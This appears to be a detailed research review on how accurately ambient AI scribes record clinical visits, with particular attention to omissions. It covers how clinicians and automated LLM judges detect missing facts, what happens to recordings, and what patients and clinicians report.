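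Physicians who grade their own drafts saw the patient, so they can notice a missing finding that no microphone picked up, which outside reviewers can't. But the physicians in the pilot graded from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. They also chose to join the pilot, and most graded fewer than the 20 drafts they had agreed to.

The bigger weakness is that physicians can report only the omissions they notice. A doctor who had forgotten the jaw ache in the chest-pain example would have graded that draft as complete. Self-grading is therefore least reliable when the doctor has also missed the omitted detail, which is when a later reviewer most needs it.

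*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, also relied on clinicians to audit their own notes. It says independent checks are difficult because the underlying models are proprietary. This is a weak reason, since a reviewer can compare a draft with a recording without knowing how the model works.

### What trials and surveys say about errors

A randomized trial is the best way to find out whether an AI scribe saves time, but the main one provides little evidence about accuracy. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use another scribe, Nabla, or write notes as usual for two months. Nabla reduced time spent in notes by 9.5% compared with usual care, while DAX made no clear difference.

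Physicians using the scribes said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average scores of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* lists omissions and wrong pronouns as the most common inaccuracies. The trial measured accuracy only by asking scribe users, so randomization does not help compare their notes with those of physicians who wrote their own. The scribe users used the software in just a third of visits, perhaps the ones they thought suited it.

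Notes in a second randomized trial received high ratings, averaging between 3.97 and 4.99 out of 5 on each aspect of quality. Consultant360, a medical news site, took this as a sign that scribes may reduce exhaustion without compromising accuracy. These scores are only modest evidence of accuracy, because reviewers at the Veterans clinics also gave high ratings to human-written notes that contained unsupported statements.

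In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 55% of the 141 GPs who used a scribe rated its output as better than their standard notes, but 32% saw errors often or always. A draft can be fuller than a hurried doctor's note and still contain mistakes. The GPs most often reported errors in consultations with several people, where a conflicting detail is also most likely to come up.

*Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* found a similar split in interviews. Of 19 comments on the tool's general quality, 11 were positive, but 28 of 33 comments on accuracy and 16 of 21 on completeness were negative. One physician said the software "would miss some of the subtleties". These figures count comments, and people are probably more likely to mention a mistake than a correct sentence.

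### Comparisons with human scribes

Some emergency departments employ people to write notes for doctors, so AI scribes can be compared with human ones. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes one such comparison across 710 encounters. AI and human scribes' notes had similar quality scores for adult patients, but the AI notes scored lower for children. Parents often speak for their children, so confusion between speakers may be part of the reason, though this explanation does not appear in the review.

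When the physicians used the AI scribe, they also typed more of the note themselves and spent more time in the notes section of the EHR. The similar scores for adults therefore do not show that the software's unedited drafts were as good as the human scribes' work.

Comparing AI with an unaided doctor requires both an AI draft and an independently written note for the same live visit. The vendor's study that found more invented details in AI notes than in physicians' notes had such pairs. A signed AI draft cannot replace the independent note, because the doctor started from the AI's text and may have kept omissions they would not have made when writing from scratch.

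### Less copied text in emergency notes

AI scribes seem to reduce the copying of old text into new notes, one of the oldest problems with electronic records. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied more than 300,000 notes from 14 emergency departments in one US network. They estimated that 9.4% of AI-assisted notes contained text copied from earlier records, compared with 18.3% of other notes.

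A plausible reason is that a scribe that drafts from the day's conversation gives clinicians new text, so they have less need to start from an old note. In the surgery study, a draft based only on the audio would not have mentioned the removed feeding tube unless someone had talked about it.

The size of the effect is less certain, because clinicians chose when to use the scribe, and the typical user did so for only 16% of notes. Kashiouris and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have reserved it for patients who could tell a clear story, and avoided it when the conversation was fragmented or the patient could not communicate. The patients seen without it may also be the ones whose old records a doctor needs to copy. The two groups can differ in age too. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a Stanford study, reports a median patient age of 38 when doctors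 used a scribe and 41 when they did not.

The measure also records whether a note contained copied text, but not how much was copied or whether it was wrong. If a scribe reads the patient's chart and paraphrases an outdated statement, software that looks for copied characters would miss it. Kashiouris and colleagues did not check the notes for factual errors, omissions or inventions, and they warn against treating text written specifically for one visit as proof of quality. Their result is good evidence that AI scribes can reduce copying, but it is still unclear whether this also makes the record more accurate.

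### Whether AI makes notes longer

The Irvine clinicians complained that drafts were "too wordy", but two studies of their edits appear to disagree about whether the clinicians shortened the drafts. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that sections averaged 205 words before editing and 210 after. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted medical terms in 71,173 sections from the same health system and found that clinicians had removed 28% of lay terms and 29% of clinical ones.

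The likely explanation is that many clinicians discarded whole sections. Zhou and colleagues excluded 32,034 pairs in which the signed version was blank, about a third of the pairs they collected. Cho and colleagues mention no such exclusion, so discarded sections may account for much of the 28–29% fall they found. When clinicians kept a section, they seem to have added about as much text as they removed.

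Neither comparison shows whether notes have become longer since scribes came into use, because both start from the AI draft. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research that associated scribes with longer notes, while the emergency medicine review cites a study that found shorter ones. A shorter note could mean greater efficiency or missing clinical details, according to the review. A longer one could contain a useful detail that a hurried doctor would have left out, or just more words to search through.

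### Whether AI makes notes sound alike

Uniform wording would make it harder to study clinicians' thinking through their language, as research on patients who later died by suicide has done. Several Irvine clinicians found the drafts generic, and one specialist said a draft "sounded like an internal medicine doctor". *Listening to the note*, another study of clinicians' views, concludes that AI scribes are changing how clinicians express their voice and expertise.

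Cho and colleagues' data offer only indirect evidence on whether notes become more alike. The number of different lay terms fell by 3.7% during editing and the number of different clinical terms by 2.2%, so the collection as a whole kept nearly all its vocabulary. Individual notes could still have become more alike. A better test would measure how similar different clinicians' notes were before and after they adopted a scribe.

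Clinicians do some of the standardizing themselves. Cho and colleagues used a dictionary to find cases where an everyday expression, such as "high blood pressure", disappeared from a section and its clinical equivalent, "hypertension", appeared. They found 7,576 apparent substitutions in 5.8% of sections. This count overstates the amount of translation, because some of the most frequent pairs were ordinary synonyms such as "therapy" and "treatment".

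Replacing "high blood pressure" with "hypertension" loses nothing, but a standard term can hide an unusual symptom, as "paraesthesia" hid the electric shock sensations in the paroxetine reports. The AI may have translated the patient's words into standard terms before the clinician saw the draft, and only comparing the draft with the transcript could show how often that happened.

### Stigmatizing words in drafts and signed notes

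Words such as "unreliable" or "poor historian" can make the next doctor less willing to believe a patient, and so less likely to take an unexpected symptom seriously. Zhou and colleagues compared 66,297 pairs of AI-drafted and signed note sections, searching for 251 words and phrases from a list of potentially stigmatizing language. They found at least one in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed versions. Clinicians added such language to 4,074 sections that had none and removed it entirely from 2,371.

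The comparison favours AI, but most of the words counted are not clearly stigmatizing. Three words, "control", "believes" and "unsure", made up 61% of matches in the drafts. A word count cannot show whether "control" refers to a patient's behaviour or to controlled blood pressure. Clinicians added "states" 1,176 times, but "unreliable" only 13 times and "poor historian" 11 times.

Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, found stigmatizing language in 2.5% of 48,651 human-written admission notes, with higher rates for Black patients. The Davis physicians reported bias in 1.1% of AI drafts. We can't tell from these figures whether AI uses such language more or less often than people do, because the studies defined it differently. Zhou and colleagues also did not compare patients of different races.

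Some words on the list also record doubt or disagreement. "Believes" can show that a statement is the patient's opinion, "unsure" can mark a gap in the patient's memory, and "declined" can record that the patient refused a treatment. "Apparently", which clinicians added 853 times, may express distrust of the patient or just show that the doctor heard something second-hand. Software that removed every word on the list would make notes sound more neutral, but it could also present a patient's belief as fact.

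## Whether reviewers notice what is missing

Logs of clinicians' edits record the mistakes they corrected but not the ones they overlooked. These matter because the usual reassurance about AI scribes is that a clinician checks every draft before signing it. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that this safeguard works only if clinicians can find the errors and do check the drafts. They say the published evidence doesn't address either condition.

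Researchers can test reviewers by planting errors in a text and counting how many they catch. The same method works for software that checks notes. A hospital could run such software on every note, but it may not be able to give every clinician enough time for a careful review.

### How many omissions clinicians find

Biro and colleagues, who tested two scribes on scripted visits, also ran a study in 2025 in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. Both rates are poor, but their similarity suggests that people are no worse at finding omissions than at finding false statements.

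Two other experiments found higher rates for omissions. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with the original conversations or hospital notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words in radiology reports.

| Text under review | Could reviewers see the source? | Omissions found |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted messages to patients | No | About a quarter to a third |
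| AI summaries of conversations and hospital stays | Yes | 50.4% |
| Radiology reports with missing words | Not needed | 61.8% (42% to 92% per reader) |

The radiologists had the easiest task, because a sentence with a missing word often looks wrong on its own. The three clinicians had the source in front of them, knew to look for missing content and spent 11.4 minutes on each document. They still missed half of what a language model had labelled as important omissions. A doctor at the end of a clinic would rarely spend that long on one note, but the doctor was at the visit and may remember what an outside reader has to look up.

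*For the record*, a 2026 review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, is more encouraging. It reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many speech-recognition errors are wrong words that a reader can see on the page, so this result may not apply to a fluent draft that leaves something out. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to identify. That seems to conflict with the planted-error study, where physicians caught both kinds of error at similar rates, but neither result comes from clinicians checking notes on their own patients.

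*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that found six omissions and one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invention, and the least experienced one left it in.

The researchers compared the omissions with what the same six physicians had written without AI. In 21 of 36 notes (58%), the physician had left out the same item as the draft. The researchers take this as a sign that the items were not very important. This is reasonable for most of them, but in the other 15 notes a physician working without AI had thought the item worth recording. Had those physicians started from the AI draft, they would have needed to notice that the item was missing in order to add it.

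### Why checking is different from writing

Raka and colleagues expect reviewing to be harder than it looks, because reviewers are likely to accept a fluent draft quickly. People also tend to trust automated output too much (automation bias). The risk may be greatest for trainees, who are still learning what a good note should contain. Raka and colleagues found no study that had measured whether trainees catch errors in AI drafts, and none of the medical school curricula they identified explicitly covered scribes. They suggest planting errors in drafts of simulated visits, both to teach trainees to catch them and to measure how well they do.

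*Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* argues that AI errors may be more uniform and less noticeable than human ones, and so more likely to get through routine review. The paper does not measure this. Uniformity could also help reviewers, because a doctor who knows that one product often leaves out the working diagnosis can check for it every time. That check would be less useful if the software's omissions varied from run to run.

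In Blease and colleagues' survey of UK GPs, 44% of those who used a scribe said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About 41% said they corrected nearly all of it, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. Like the physicians who graded their own drafts, these GPs could report only the errors they noticed.

### How well automated judges find errors

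Developers often check AI-written notes with a second language model, called a judge, which reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. Fox and colleagues, who audited three commercial scribes, published a companion study of such judges in August 2026. To test the judges fairly, they needed notes that each had exactly one known error.

They had a model list the facts that each transcript established and had other models audit the list. They used the list to repair a clinician's note or an authored one, then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed or one statement added or altered. This produced 500 pairs of sound and flawed notes. The main test used 293 pairs with an omission and 202 with added or altered content.

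The judge scored both notes in a pair without knowing which was flawed. If it gave the flawed note a lower score in w of n pairs and the same score in t pairs, its result was

(w + t/2) / n.

A judge that guessed would get about 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. Fox and colleagues tried eight designs, varying what they asked the judge to check, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether they asked it once or eight times. Four of the eight designs show the range of results.

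| What the judge checked | Form of answer | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy | Score, asked eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes or no, asked once | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 |

The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Even 0.63 overstates how well they would detect omissions in a hospital, because a hospital has no sound copy of the note to compare with the flawed one. When the best design judged single notes, it flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the sound ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The yes-or-no judges that checked for completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about a third of the sound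 ones.

Most of these results come from one OpenAI model with its reasoning switched off, which keeps such checks fast and cheap. A model from Google's Gemini family had the same weakness when it compared pairs, scoring 0.96 for added or altered content and 0.68 for omissions with one of the designs. It did better on single notes, flagging 19.9% of those with an omission and 2.1% of the sound ones. Letting the OpenAI model reason at length raised one design's score for omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but it also improved detection of added and altered content, so omissions remained harder to detect.

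Composo, where Fox and colleagues work, uses a judge whose original prompt included the sentence "Omissions are NOT errors." Deleting that sentence did not help. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection only from 13.1% to 25.6%, and the judge still wrongly flagged 12.1% of sound notes. A hospital buying a checking tool should ask whether the vendor counts omissions as errors, because a note can pass an accuracy check even if it leaves out much of the visit.

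### Why a missing fact is hard for a model to find

A judge can check "No shortness of breath" in the draft from the chest-pain visit by searching the transcript for support. The draft has no sentence about the jaw ache to check, so the judge has to notice the ache in the transcript, decide that it belongs in the note, and then confirm that the note never mentions it.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, showed that models had trouble noticing what was missing even when they didn't have to decide what was important. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. They gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. The best model had an average F-measure of 71%. When the researchers instead inserted unrelated lines for the models to find, the three models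 they tested scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code.

A simple program that compares two files line by line could do this task perfectly. Fu and colleagues suspect that language models struggle with it because of attention, the mechanism a model uses to find the parts of its input relevant to the text it is processing. A deleted line leaves nothing for attention to find. When the researchers put a marker in each gap, performance improved by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker would also show a human reader where to look.

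These scores are from models available in early 2025, and current ones may do much better on the same test. But the medical task is harder. A clinical note rewrites the transcript instead of just deleting lines from it, so a judge cannot match the two line by line. Nobody can mark the gaps in advance either, because finding them is the judge's task.

Models also had this weakness when they reviewed answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers used to mark tests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in such keys and found that models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times more often than missing ones. The ratio is this high partly because the models rarely reported that anything was missing. They reported wrongly included answers 30 percentage points more often when a key contained them than when the key was correct. For missing answers,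 the difference was 9 points, which could be chance.

Chen and colleagues warn that if a review process mostly removes wrong entries from a key, omissions will make up a larger share of its remaining errors. The same could happen to notes, because a judge that reliably finds invented content but not omissions would make drafts more accurate but no more complete.

In a related test, models had to list every item that satisfied a rule. Without reasoning, they were much worse at this than at judging items one by one. Reasoning nearly closed the gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 when the rule was simple, such as finding words with a double letter, but medicine has no comparably simple rule for what belongs in a note.

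### Checking the facts one at a time

Fox and colleagues got better results by turning the search for something missing into a series of questions about things that might be present. Their method has four steps:

1. A model lists the medically relevant facts in the transcript without seeing the note. There were about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes facts that the transcript doesn't support and grades the rest by how much their loss would matter.
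3. The judge checks whether each fact appears in the note.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

For the chest-pain visit, the list might include "jaw aches when the pain comes on". The judge would then only have to check whether the note mentions the jaw ache.

They also tested a cheaper version in which one model lists the facts and checks them in a single call. Software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the best-scoring versions had given them a prompt telling the judge to list the facts first. This prompt worked well only when the judge had room to reason.

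| | Separate checks | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Sound notes that it wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the clinician sees | The missing fact and its grade | A score |

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 drafts and 154 of them contain an important omission, about the rate Fox and colleagues found in their audit of commercial scribes. The separate checks would flag about 38 of those 154 and about 23 of the other notes. The single call would flag about 57 of the 154 and about 52 of the others. Either would be a useful addition to a clinician's review, but both would miss most of the omissions.

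A further experiment helps explain why the method works. Giving an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised its result for omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Checking each fact separately raised it to 0.79. One missing fact among dozens of correct ones barely changes an overall score. Sound notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and flawed ones 92.9%, so no cut-off separated them well. The rule in step 4 avoids this problem because a single missing critical fact triggers it.

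That rule also limits how well the method can catch missing anomalies and dissenting details, because it ignores any fact that the model did not grade as critical. When the researchers extended it to supporting facts, it flagged 59.0% of the notes with an omission but also 35.7% of the sound ones, because good notes routinely leave such facts out. In a patient with chest pain, a model might well grade the jaw ache as critical but might give a lower grade to the wife's remark about the stairs, and a draft that left out her remark would then pass.

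The test notes each contained one planted error, but real drafts often have several, so Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 drafts from the commercial scribes. The separate checks flagged 51.7% of the drafts with a verified omission and 22.4% of those with no verified errors. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms were probably real omissions, since the earlier audit did not count debatable cases as errors. After the researchers reset the threshold for the single call, it flagged 32.2% of the drafts with an omission and 5.2% of the others. A hospital would need to reset the threshold using its own notes before relying on the tool.

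The researchers designed the separate checks themselves, but they released the prompts, test notes and results. The separate checks disagreed with the best ordinary judge on ten notes, and a physician on the team, who did not know which method had produced which result, agreed with the separate checks on all ten. The method is weak at finding invented details, because adding one does not remove any of the listed facts. A hospital would need another judge to check for them.

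### Facts that appear more than once

Clinical notes repeat facts even when nobody has copied anything from an earlier visit. In the sound notes that Fox and colleagues prepared, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. A penicillin allergy, for example, might appear under "Allergies" and again in the plan as the reason for choosing another antibiotic.

This repetition protects information. If the software drops the allergy from one section, a careful reader can still find it in the other. The researchers noticed this when they tried to remove facts completely. In 55 of 126 attempts, the edited note failed their checks, mostly because some trace of the fact remained or it no longer read naturally. Repetition can also expose an error, as in the surgical note about the feeding tube.

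But the surviving mention also makes the omission harder to detect. A judge that looks for the allergy anywhere in the note will find it in the plan and report nothing wrong. The single-call method flagged 53.3% of notes from which a fact had disappeared completely. It flagged only 7.0% of the 57 notes that still had a full second mention of the fact, about the same as its false-alarm rate. The separate checks flagged none of the 57.

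Such a note is often fine for someone who reads to the end, since it still contains the fact. In 37 of 61 such notes, the surviving mention was in the assessment or plan, which most readers would look at. But in 55 of the 61, it was under a different heading from the one it was dropped from, so a reader who relied on the headings could miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which could detect a fact that is in the wrong place, but they have not tested this.

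### Marks that show clinicians where to look

Software can help clinicians by marking passages instead of judging the whole note. Some scribes let a doctor click on a sentence in the draft to see the part of the transcript behind it. This should make invented statements easier to spot, because their links will lead to nothing relevant. It does not help with an omitted jaw ache, because the draft has no sentence about it to click on, so software has to mark omissions in the transcript.

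Bedi and colleagues built a system that puts red flags on summary sentences that may lack support and blue flags on source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. A language model rates each source sentence five times for importance and for whether the summary covers it. A sentence gets a blue flag if its average scores for importance and for being missing both exceed set thresholds.

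The thresholds come from example documents with known omissions. For each document, the researchers calculate

omissions without a flag / all omissions,

and choose thresholds that keep the average of this fraction below a target, in this case 15%. The method gives 95% confidence that the average will stay below the target for similar documents. It does not guarantee that any particular document is complete. It also depends on what counts as an omission in the examples, which another language model had labelled.

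In the clinicians' test, clinicians found 50.4% of omissions without flags. With flags, the software marked 56.7% and the clinicians found another 22.3%, for a total of 79.0%, with no increase in time.

The 79% counts every flagged omission, whether or not the clinician did anything about it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be chance in a study of 75 reviews. An automated check of the edited summaries found similar reductions in omissions with and without flags. Clinicians also edited unsupported sentences at similar rates with and without red flags. The flags clearly showed clinicians more of the missing content, but there is no good evidence yet that they led to better summaries.

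The number of flags is another problem. The system flagged 29% of the source sentences for conversations between doctors and patients, but 62–66% for hospital stays and discharge summaries, so a clinician who followed every flag there would reread most of the record. The method is therefore more practical for a scribe's draft of one visit than for a summary of a long stay.

### What happens to recordings and drafts

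All these automated checks need the source. The fact list comes from the transcript, and the blue flags need source text to mark. Once the recording and transcript are gone, a reviewer with only the note cannot recover what it left out, because of the data-processing inequality. The main alternative is the clinician's memory, which fades.

GAO warned in July 2026 that some tools may not keep recordings, and retention practices differ by vendor. A hospital might therefore be able to audit last year's notes from one scribe but not another, even if both drafted notes equally well.

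There are good reasons to delete recordings. GAO lists breaches of personal information among the risks, and notes that patients may not always know they are being recorded. A recording also holds much more than a note. The audio of the chest-pain visit contains the voices of both husband and wife and anything private they mentioned in passing. Keeping every recording indefinitely would create a large store of sensitive conversations, most of which nobody would need to check.

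A hospital could reduce the conflict by running automated checks before it deletes the audio and keeping a random sample of the recordings for human audits. It could also keep the list of facts from each transcript, which would take little space and reveal less than the audio. But a model would have made that list, so a reviewer could not use it to find details the model left out.

At least one US state has stricter rules for police reports. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires law enforcement agencies to keep the first AI-written draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the agency must keep a record of who used the software and of any video or audio the software used.

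Keeping the first draft lets a defence lawyer see what the officer changed, such as a deleted "possibly", but not what the software left out. To find those omissions, the lawyer would have to compare the draft with the body-camera footage, so a record of which footage the software used may be just as important as the draft. The same limit applies to hospitals that store AI drafts alongside signed notes.

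### Patients who check their own notes

Patients can notice omissions without a recording because they know what they told the doctor, and many can now read their notes online. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, surveyed patients at three US health organizations before AI scribes were common. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note, about one in five reported a mistake, and about 42% of those considered it serious.

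Patients judged these to be mistakes, and the researchers did not check the notes against recordings. Patients can be wrong about what happened, as some were about safety-netting advice in the study of telephone consultations. But they are well placed to correct errors about their own lives, such as a spouse's transplant recorded in the wrong medical history. They are less likely to notice that a doctor considered a diagnosis without mentioning it.

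Patients who are very ill, read little English or have no online access are less likely to check their notes. A correction helps later readers only if somebody adds it to the record. In the chest-pain example, the man might notice that his jaw ache is missing from the note. His wife is most likely to notice that her remark about the stairs is missing too, but he would have to show her the note.

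## Accounts from patients, clinicians, social workers and police

Patients who find a mistake in a note can tell their doctor, a watchdog or a newspaper. Researchers have also asked clinicians, social workers and police officers what they think of AI-drafted records. These accounts can show that an error happened and sometimes how someone found it, but they provide little evidence of how common such errors are.

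### What a microphone misses

In *Beyond productivity* (2026), Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh reviewed 27 articles on how health services are adopting AI scribes. According to Medical Economics, they concluded that the resulting notes leave out much of the patient's own story, including their values and what the illness has been like for them. The notes also omit the small talk at the start of a visit, which can be highly informative to a clinician. The transcript doesn't capture gestures, facial expressions or silence, which can be a sign of hesitation or discomfort.

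In the chest-pain example, the man answered his wife's remark about the stairs with a shrug. A transcript would include her remark but not the shrug, so a reader could not tell whether he had conceded the point, dismissed it or not heard it.

A doctor who saw the shrug could write "husband unsure", but might well leave it out. Even before AI scribes, fewer than half of the notes at the Veterans clinics included the psychosocial issues that patients had raised.

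The review is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Only 13 of its 27 articles were empirical studies, and the reviewers acknowledge that they drew largely on editorials and opinion pieces for their account of the risks. They also did not search preprints or follow up the references in the articles they found. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on how to evaluate AI documentation, treats the loss of narrative and the effects on clinical reasoning as "plausible, measurable hypotheses" rather than established harms. That description seems right for most of these claims. A microphone clearly can't record a gesture, but it is unknown how often the missing gesture would have changed a patient's care.

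### Answers that are not words

The Edinburgh reviewers also discuss sounds such as "um" and "mm-hm", which speech recognition software often gets wrong or leaves out. Patients sometimes use these sounds to answer questions, and "uh-huh", meaning yes, sounds much like "uh-uh", meaning no.

Tran, Latif and colleagues (2023), in *Mm-hm, Uh-uh*, measured how often software loses these sounds. They had two people read transcripts of 36 real primary care visits aloud in a sound studio, then ran the recordings through two speech recognition products designed for medical conversations, one from Google and one from Amazon.

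The visits contained 135,647 spoken words, of which 3,284 were sounds of this kind. Only 76 of them, about two per visit, conveyed clinically relevant information, and patients made all but one of those. For example, a doctor asked whether the patient had had any surgery apart from a hysterectomy, and the patient answered "uh-uh".

| Error rate | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| All spoken words | 11.8% | 12.8% |
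| Common sounds such as "um" and "mm-hm" | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Sounds that conveyed clinical information | 94.7% | 98.7% |

Some errors were harmless because the software substituted a sound with the same meaning, but the meaning was lost in 72 of the 76 cases with Google's product and 67 with Amazon's. Neither product turned a yes into a no. Usually the error left a question with no clear answer, which a language model then has to handle when it drafts the note. In the 2026 audit of commercial scribes, one draft filled such a gap with an aspirin allergy.

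Tran and colleagues ran this test in November 2021, and current software may do far better. The studio recordings had no background noise or strong accents, so the same products would probably have done worse in a clinic. The researchers did not judge how serious each loss would have been.

Tran and colleagues put 2,047 of the sounds in a category for fillers and stumbles, and counted none of these as clinically relevant. If a doctor asks about alcohol and the patient says "um, no, not really", the study would class the "um" as a filler, although the doctor might hear it as a reason to ask again. The figures are therefore good evidence that software of that period lost short answers, but they do not measure how often it lost signs of doubt.

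### What patients may keep to themselves

Some information may be lost because patients choose not to share it. The Edinburgh reviewers found that they may be reluctant to talk about substance use, domestic abuse or mental health when software is recording them.

Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began looking into AI scribes after patients complained of errors in their records. For its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), the polling company YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 4,039 adults in April 2026. Of these, 48% said they would be comfortable with an AI scribe at a routine health check, compared with 29% for a conversation about sexual health, 28% for mental health and 23% for domestic abuse.

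These answers describe how people expect to feel, not what they have done. Many people would also find it hard to discuss abuse with a doctor who was typing, so the lower figures may partly reflect the topics. A better test would compare how often patients raise abuse or drinking in visits with and without a scribe.

The watchdog also collected 44 stories through a survey open to anyone. One patient learned only afterwards that the GP had used AI, and wrote, "I certainly would not have shared some of what I did". If the patient had known, that information would have been missing from both the recording and the note, so comparing them could not have revealed the loss.

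Most of those polled (81%) wanted clinicians to tell them about the software and ask for consent, so keeping quiet about it would be a poor solution. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used. Healthwatch England recommends that clinicians switch the scribe off for sensitive topics if the patient asks. *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (Digital Health, 2026) reports that participants in a public dialogue also wanted the option to refuse, particularly in sensitive consultations.

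Few patients seem to refuse consent. Of the 89 GPs who routinely asked for it in the survey by Blease and colleagues, 79 said that no more than a tenth of patients declined. But patients who consent may still not speak freely. Healthwatch England points out that someone who is uncomfortable asking the doctor to turn off the scribe may just avoid the subject they don't want recorded.

### What clinicians gain

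Clinicians who like AI scribes often say it is because they can look at the patient. Bengi Beyzade, a London GP quoted in *Six things every doctor needs to know about AI scribes* (Marshall, 2026), takes no notes during consultations and describes being "100% focused on the patient". Of the 141 scribe users in the survey of UK GPs, 80% said they spent less time on documentation and 70% said the software reduced their mental workload.

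Measured time savings are more modest. Medical Economics describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five US health systems. Those who adopted a scribe saved 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, but the time they spent in the record outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Not having to type while listening could still matter a great deal to a tired doctor.

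This benefit could make up for some of what the microphone misses, because a doctor watching the patient is more likely to see the fist on the breastbone than one looking at a screen. The observation helps the doctor make that day's decisions, but it helps someone who later reads the record only if the doctor says it aloud or adds it to the draft.

### What clinicians find missing

Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, studied a pilot in general practices and hospital clinics in the English Midlands. They interviewed 45 people, including clinicians, medical secretaries, managers and software suppliers, and watched 16 hours of consultations. Many clinicians reported better eye contact and fewer distractions. They also said the software was poor at capturing the reasoning behind their questions, and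 they had to add doses and relevant parts of the patient's history.

Some clinicians changed how they talked so that the scribe would record their thinking. One GP spoke "as if there was a ghost in the room" and felt more robotic as a result. Others thought that explaining their reasoning aloud was good practice. Explaining it aloud probably improves the record and lets the patient hear it. But a doctor may not want to voice every suspicion in front of the patient, and a draft based on audio can't include those left unsaid.

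The drafts were also harder to use at the next visit. One GP said it took five minutes to read about the last visit, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own brief notes. A few users found that the AI summaries did not help them remember the consultation as their own notes did. This could make a later investigation harder if the recording is gone. The University of Edinburgh review *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* also mentions clinicians who did not recognize their own notes or remember the patient. It is not independent confirmation, because its three authors all worked on the Midlands study.

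The people in the pilot were confident with technology and open to AI, so hostility to it is unlikely to explain their complaints. Some of the problems may have been specific to the product, which was hard to customize. The follow-up interviews also took place only about a month after clinicians began using it. None of them supported a full rollout of that system at the time, though most expected it to improve.

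In the survey by Blease and colleagues, two GPs commented on the loss of doubts and anomalies. One wrote, "The notes don't capture the uncertainty and art of general practice". The other complained that the scribe "makes every consult look the same", which made reviewing the notes less meaningful. These are two people's views, and only 29 of the 141 users left a comment. The comments are worth taking seriously mainly because they fit the experiments in which language models made tentative medical statements sound more certain.

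### Social work case files

Social workers use similar tools to record assessments and visits. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes software that transcribes an assessment meeting and summarizes it in a standardized template. The resulting file can influence decisions about a person's care.

The main British study comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an organization that advises on social care law, the institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland during 2025. Many were enthusiastic about the tools. *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), by the institute's Imogen Parker, argues that they could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care.

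The institute also warned that unpredictable outputs can put harmful inaccuracies into official documents. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the Christian charity CARE, mentions false warnings of suicidal ideation in official records. A social worker who attended the meeting has a good chance of spotting such a mistake, because it is alarming and appears on the page.

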